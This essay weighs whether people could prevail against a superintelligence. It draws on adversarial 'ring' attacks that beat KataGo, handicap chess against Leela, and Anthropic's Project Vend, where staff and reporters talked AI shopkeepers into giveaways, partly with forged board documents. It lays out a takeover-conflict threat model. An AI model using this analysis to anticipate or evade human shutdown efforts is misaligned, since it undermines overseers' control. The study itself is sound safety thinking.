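The adversary is very weak at Go. One of the researchers, a novice, beat it by 36.5 points playing black and by 65.5 playing white. It also played more than 2,300 games against the public during a month on an online server and earned a beginner's rank.

The adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and ordinary amateurs beat the adversary. This is *non-transitivity*, as in rock-paper-scissors. By the Elo formula, a player who scores 95.7 percent is about 540 points stronger than the opponent. That would rank the adversary above KataGo, and therefore above every human, which is absurd because amateurs beat it. Some researchers had expected games like Go to become more transitive as players improved, so that such loops would appear only among weak players.

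People can use the trick too. Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert on the team, learned it by studying the adversary's games and then played without computer help. Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, a version of KataGo built by other people and the strongest program on the server. Pelrine also won after giving the program nine free stones at the start, a head start that would let a human professional beat anyone. Other players have since used the trick against several more top programs.

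Pelrine outsmarted these programs by any reasonable standard, since he didn't win through force, numbers or luck. But the trick he used was discovered by a computer search, after professionals and enthusiasts had used KataGo for about three years without noticing the flaw. The search used about 14 percent as much computing power as KataGo's own training.

The most likely cause is the way these programs learn. KataGo improved by playing against itself. In theory, an idealised version of this training leads to unexploitable play, meaning no opponent can push the result below the game's minimax value. But KataGo rarely built rings when it played itself, so it had little chance to learn that they can be dangerous.

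### Attempts to repair it

Beginning in December 2022, Wu had about one in 1,250 of KataGo's training games start from positions he had hand-picked, in which someone was carrying out the ring trick. Over the next six months the adversary's win rate fell until it lost all 50 games against one of the new networks, even when KataGo searched only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, using about half as much computing power as before, and it won 47 percent of 400 games against the same network at 4,096 visits. It still used rings, but built them slightly differently.

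Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three kinds of repair more thoroughly. One was Wu's method, and he had kept adding positions as players found variations. According to *Beyond the Board*, the team's plain-language account, a new adversary beat a network from December 2023 in 65 percent of games when the network used 4,096 visits a move, and in 27 percent when it used 65,536. Wu added that adversary's positions too, but another adversary then won 56 percent of its games against the May 2024 network at 65,536 visits a move. The researchers think KataGo needs only about a thousandth of that many visits to be superhuman.

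The team tried to fix the weakness by training KataGo against an adversary, then training the adversary against the improved KataGo, for nine rounds. The final KataGo beat every earlier adversary in the great majority of games, but the last adversary still beat it 42 percent of the time at 65,536 visits. A new adversary, trained with less than 5 percent of the computing power used to train the final KataGo, won 81 percent of games against it at 512 visits, though only 4 percent at 4,096.

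They also tested whether the flaw came from KataGo's type of neural network, which builds up its judgment from small patches of the board. They trained a strong Go program with a different type, a vision transformer, and it lost 78 percent of its games to an adversary at 65,536 visits.

Almost all the successful attacks were versions of the ring trick. One exception was the "gift" attack, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason. It won 91 percent of games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits, but it worked less well when KataGo searched further. KataGo's developer wrote in the forum discussion of *Beyond the Board* that two of the other attacks also use rings, although they look different.

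A human who loses to the ring trick needs only a sentence of advice, such as "count the empty points around your own ring." KataGo was trained on many examples of the trick and still lost to small variations. This may be a weakness of KataGo more than of machines in general. Its network cannot take advice, whereas a superintelligence would by definition be very good at working out why it had lost.

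Tseng and colleagues found that blocking any one attack took little computing power, and that finding new attacks took about 18 times as much as defending against them. They suggest that a program might become safe after training against enough different attacks. Nobody seems to have published a complete fix or a stronger attack since.

### Go in 2026

In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player, beat the Go program KataGo two games to one in Seoul, as The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports. He received a two-stone handicap, worth about 18 points. He also had far more time, with five hours a game while KataGo had 20 seconds a move and could not think during his turns, according to Yangcheng Evening News' *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026).

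The reports of the games describe ordinary Go, with no ring trick. Shin had spent months studying KataGo, and he planned to keep the game simple so that his head start would last. He lost the first game after a single serious error in one corner, although his estimated chance of winning had been above 99 percent. In the second, he followed a standard sequence of more than 50 moves without a mistake, which settled a quarter of the board before the real fighting began (*‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match*, Korea JoongAng Daily). He won that game by 4.5 points and the third by 11.5.

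Some analysts had thought that Shin Jin-seo would need six stones. International Business Times' *World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats AI KataGo 2-1* reports that he said before the match that beating AI in an even game is currently impossible. Afterwards, he said he couldn't be confident of consistently beating KataGo even with two stones.

Oddly, a professional with so much at stake didn't build a ring. He may have thought it unsporting, or the organisers may have asked him not to. The technique may also have become too hard. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the researchers' collection of game records, includes a game that Pelrine won by hand in March 2024 against a retrained KataGo, but the program was using almost no search. According to the page, the technique requires more precision as the program searches further, and people find it difficult to learn.

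### What the trick depended on

Four things made the attack on KataGo possible, and a real conflict with a superintelligence would provide some of them but not others.

KataGo did not learn from its defeats, because its network changes only when someone retrains it. Most AI models in use today are similar in this respect, since a company trains a model and then runs many identical copies. A trick that worked on one copy would work on the rest until the company intervened. But a superintelligence could presumably remember a loss and tell its other copies how it happened, so a trick might work against it only once.

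The adversary also needed an enormous number of practice games against KataGo and access to a copy of its network. People could get both before a conflict. A company that builds a powerful system can run it in a sealed test environment as often as it likes, and anybody can do the same with a model whose weights are public. Pelrine's wins against programs that the adversary had never played suggest that practising on a similar system may be enough. Once a conflict started, though, the machine would have no reason to let anyone practise against it.

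The adversary lost nearly all of its early games, and losing did it no harm. Being able to lose safely is the condition a real conflict is least likely to meet. A failed attempt to shut down a hostile machine would reveal people's methods to it, and if the stakes were high enough, there might be no second attempt.

Finally, the flaw was narrow but decisive, because losing one large ring of stones loses a game of Go. A superintelligence would probably have narrow flaws too, as Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect of any mind very unlike ours. But it might lose only some money or one of its many computers to such a flaw, and could then carry on.

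So people are much more likely to find such a trick before they release a machine than after it has turned against them. Even the test conditions favored the researchers, since KataGo had no information about being tested and couldn't have faked or hidden a weakness.

### Chess with a piece missing

In chess, a stronger player can give *odds* by starting without one of their pieces. Odds games measure how much extra material makes up for a lack of skill. Hoel was guessing at that amount when he imagined beating a machine that had only its king and pawns.

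Chess engines used to be poor at odds chess, in which the stronger side starts with less material. An engine normally looks for the objectively best move, but when it starts a piece down, every move loses against perfect play. The grandmaster Matthew Sadler explains that in odds chess the best moves matter much less than keeping the position tense, and that the stronger side may even have to give up more pawns to do so. Developers have therefore trained special versions of Leela Chess Zero, a free neural-network engine, to give odds to people. The grandmaster Larry Kaufman runs them on his home computers, where they had played more than a million games by December 2025.

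One of the first of these versions played an unofficial match without a knight against the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman. Leela Chess Zero's *Fine tuning Lc0 network for odds games* (2024) reports that the program won 14 games, drew 2 and lost 2. In January 2025 the former US champion Joel Benjamin narrowly beat Leela in a match at full tournament speed. Kaufman gives the scores of that match and several others in the forum thread *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (Blass and Kaufman, 2025). The table shows Leela's results in some of these contests, counting a draw as half a point.

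| Leela plays without | Human's time for the game | Human opponent | Leela's share of the points |
|---|---|---|---|
| A knight | 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | Fabiano Caruana, then world number two | 94% of 9 games |
| A knight | 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best players | 88% of 16 games |
| A knight | 15 minutes, plus 10 seconds a move | Aleksandr Lenderman, grandmaster | 83% of 18 games |
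| A knight | Full tournament time | Joel Benjamin, grandmaster | 44% of 8 games |
| A rook | 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | Grandmasters in the world's top 50 | 75% of 59 games |
| A rook | 90 minutes, plus 30 seconds a move | Strong club players and masters | 71% of 31 games |
| A queen | 1 minute | Online players rated above 3,000 at that speed | 81% of 446 games |

Time matters almost as much as material. Benjamin is a weaker player than Caruana, but he did far better because he had hours to think, while Leela took only a second or so per move. The grandmaster Awonder Liang also did better with more time. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) reports that Liang won one of 14 games at knight odds, drew seven and lost six, and that all six losses came in the ten games he played at the fastest speed.

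The 31 slower games at rook odds come from an event at a Jerusalem chess club in November 2025. The players, whose average rating was 2,166, scored only 29 percent, although people had long assumed that a master with an extra rook and plenty of time would beat any opponent. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) compares their moves with those of the engine Stockfish. Nobody won with an accuracy below 97 percent, and some players lost with 92 percent. Leela kept the positions so complicated that most players eventually overlooked something, and a few more small errors were then enough for it to win.

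The report estimates that at tournament speed, a match at rook odds would be even for someone rated about 2,400, an international master, and a match at knight odds would be even for someone rated about 2,600, a strong grandmaster. Comparing results in slow games with those of the top grandmasters in fast ones, it also estimates that at rook odds, having 90 minutes instead of three is worth about 600 rating points to the human.

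These figures give a rough estimate of a knight's value. The best engines are rated around 3,700. If Leela's rating is close to that, an extra knight lets a player rated 2,600 play on roughly even terms with an opponent rated 1,100 points higher. Without the knight, the human would score about one point in 560 games under the Elo formula. The estimate is rough because engines earn their ratings almost entirely against other engines.

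A large enough handicap does close the gap. The best players can beat Leela when it starts without its queen, if they have a little more than a minute. In early 2026, Kaufman offered $300 to the first strong titled player to come out ahead over 30 games in a row when Leela started without its queen and the human without a knight. Players had three minutes, plus a second per move. International masters and grandmasters played more than 400 games at this speed, and only one of them, Jeffery Xiong, came out ahead. Xiong, one of the best fast players in the world, won 20 to 14 after a losing first day. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that people took more than 70 moves on average to beat the program, and that they often failed to win endgames in which they were still a piece ahead.

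Nakamura has played Leela in fast games at all three handicaps. According to Kaufman's *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (2025), Nakamura drew a match at queen odds with a minute a game, lost 14 to 2 at knight odds, and lost 9.5 to 4.5 at rook odds. He had expected the extra rook to make more difference than it did.

A commenter on that thread thought Leela did so well because it plays tricky moves that catch people out, which probably wouldn't work against other engines. Kaufman disagreed, pointing out that a player who is behind should avoid even trades against any opponent, since being down nine to eight is better than being down five to four. That is also good advice for the weaker side in other kinds of conflict. Shin did the reverse when he used up a quarter of the board to protect his lead.

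Shin noticed that KataGo doesn't take desperate risks when it is behind, and called this a weakness. Leela's odds versions do take such risks. If somebody trained KataGo to give handicaps in the same way, Shin might well need more than two stones.

### Mistakes that don't cost the game

An engine can misjudge a position badly and still be unbeatable. The forum essay *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)* gives an example in which White has extra pieces, including rooks, but no way to break through. Black can draw by moving the king back and forth. A beginner can see this, but Stockfish, like the engine Leela, rates the position as clearly winning for White. Stockfish revises its estimate only when its search looks far enough ahead to reach the rule that a game is drawn after 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move.

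Chess players call such a position a *fortress*, and fortresses also occur in normal play. The essay's author once spent a long time on a puzzle with a friend, calculated ten moves ahead to a fortress, and submitted a draw as the answer. The engine marked this wrong but changed its evaluation when they played the moves out.

Stockfish still beats every human player. Its rating of about 3,700 is more than 800 points above the human record of 2,882, so in theory even Magnus Carlsen at his best would score about one point in a hundred games against it. Another engine, Komodo, beat Nakamura in November 2020 after starting two pawns down. The essay concludes that an AI could likewise lack some abilities that any person has and still win a struggle for control of the future.

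Unlike a ring in Go, a fortress is hard to bring about against a much stronger player, and it only saves a draw. Stockfish's developers have mostly left the flaw alone. One commenter explains that they accept a change only if it wins more games against other versions of the program, and that detecting fortresses has not been worth the extra complexity. A flaw that opponents can't exploit hardly matters by that standard.

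However, a draw might be all that people need. Someone defending a power station only has to keep the attacker out, not defeat it. If a superintelligence misjudged defensive positions the way Stockfish misjudges fortresses, people could hold a position it had expected to take.

### A shopkeeper that people could talk round

Board games have fixed rules, and the programs that play them are specialized. In early 2025, the AI company Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs ran a more open-ended experiment called Project Vend, in which Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. They instructed the model, nicknamed Claudius, to make a profit. It chose what to stock, set the prices and dealt with customers through the office messaging system.

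Anthropic's staff easily persuaded Claudius to hand out discount codes, lower prices after people had already agreed to them, and give some things away. When one employee asked for a tungsten cube, Claudius stocked up on metal cubes and sold them for less than it had paid. Someone pointed out that an employee discount made little sense when nearly all the customers were employees. Claudius agreed and announced that it would stop, but it was offering discounts again within days and lost money over the month.

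Later models did better, though people could still trick them. In December 2025 Anthropic described a second phase, in which Claude Sonnet 4 and then Sonnet 4.5 ran the shop with better tools, stricter procedures and a second AI agent as their boss. The shop mostly stopped losing money. But the AI running it nearly signed a contract to buy onions at a fixed price in the future, and stopped only when another employee mentioned that a 1958 US law bans such contracts.

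The same month, *The Wall Street Journal* described having one of these machines in its newsroom. Its reporters convinced the AI shopkeeper to set all its prices to zero and to buy a PlayStation, which it gave away. After Anthropic added the AI boss, the reporters forged documents from a company board meeting to make the agents believe the boss had lost its authority. The machine ended up more than $1,000 in debt.

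Ordinary customers tricked Claude even though it knew far more than most of them about business, law and chemistry. But it was worse than them at other things, such as remembering last week's mistakes and suspecting people's motives. Like the adversary in Go, the customers also had unlimited attempts and nothing to lose. Developers train Claude to be helpful, so it may have been less outwitted than too eager to please. A machine with a strong goal of its own would have less reason to give things away.

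Claude Sonnet 4.5 was never close to a superintelligence, and companies have released much more capable models since then. The experiment mainly shows that a general system can be knowledgeable and still judge people poorly, at least at that level of capability.

### What a board leaves out

Players take turns in Go and chess, so KataGo could think a thousand times faster than Shin without getting an extra move. In a real conflict, a machine that thought faster could often take more actions too, at least when sending messages or moving money rather than building factories. Leela's results suggest that thinking time matters a great deal, since people who had hours did much better than those who had minutes. Anyone in a conflict with a faster mind would want to slow everything down, but the machine would also influence the pace.

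Both chess players can also see the whole board. When Leela starts without a knight, everyone knows what is missing and roughly what it is worth. People facing a superintelligence would start with an apparent advantage, since they would own the power stations and factories, but they might not know which of these the machine could already control. The reporters who forged the board documents won by changing what the agents believed about the situation. Chess doesn't allow this, but a superintelligence could do it to people.

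Board games also exclude some human advantages. Shin could not consult ten other professionals, look up the answer on another copy of KataGo, or ask the organisers to cut the power. In chess, a person with a copy of Stockfish can play about evenly against Stockfish. People might have AI systems on their side in a real conflict, and the odds results would then understate their chances.

Games show that a big lead in skill doesn't guarantee a win, and that people tend to underestimate how much of a head start they need against a stronger player. But the size of the head start needed to make up for a gap in skill has been measured only for games. Players could work out what a rook is worth against Leela because they had thousands of games from nearly the same starting position, with results that nobody disputes. There is no such record for conflicts between people and a far more intelligent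 agent, so nobody can say whether owning all the power stations would be a small advantage or a large one.
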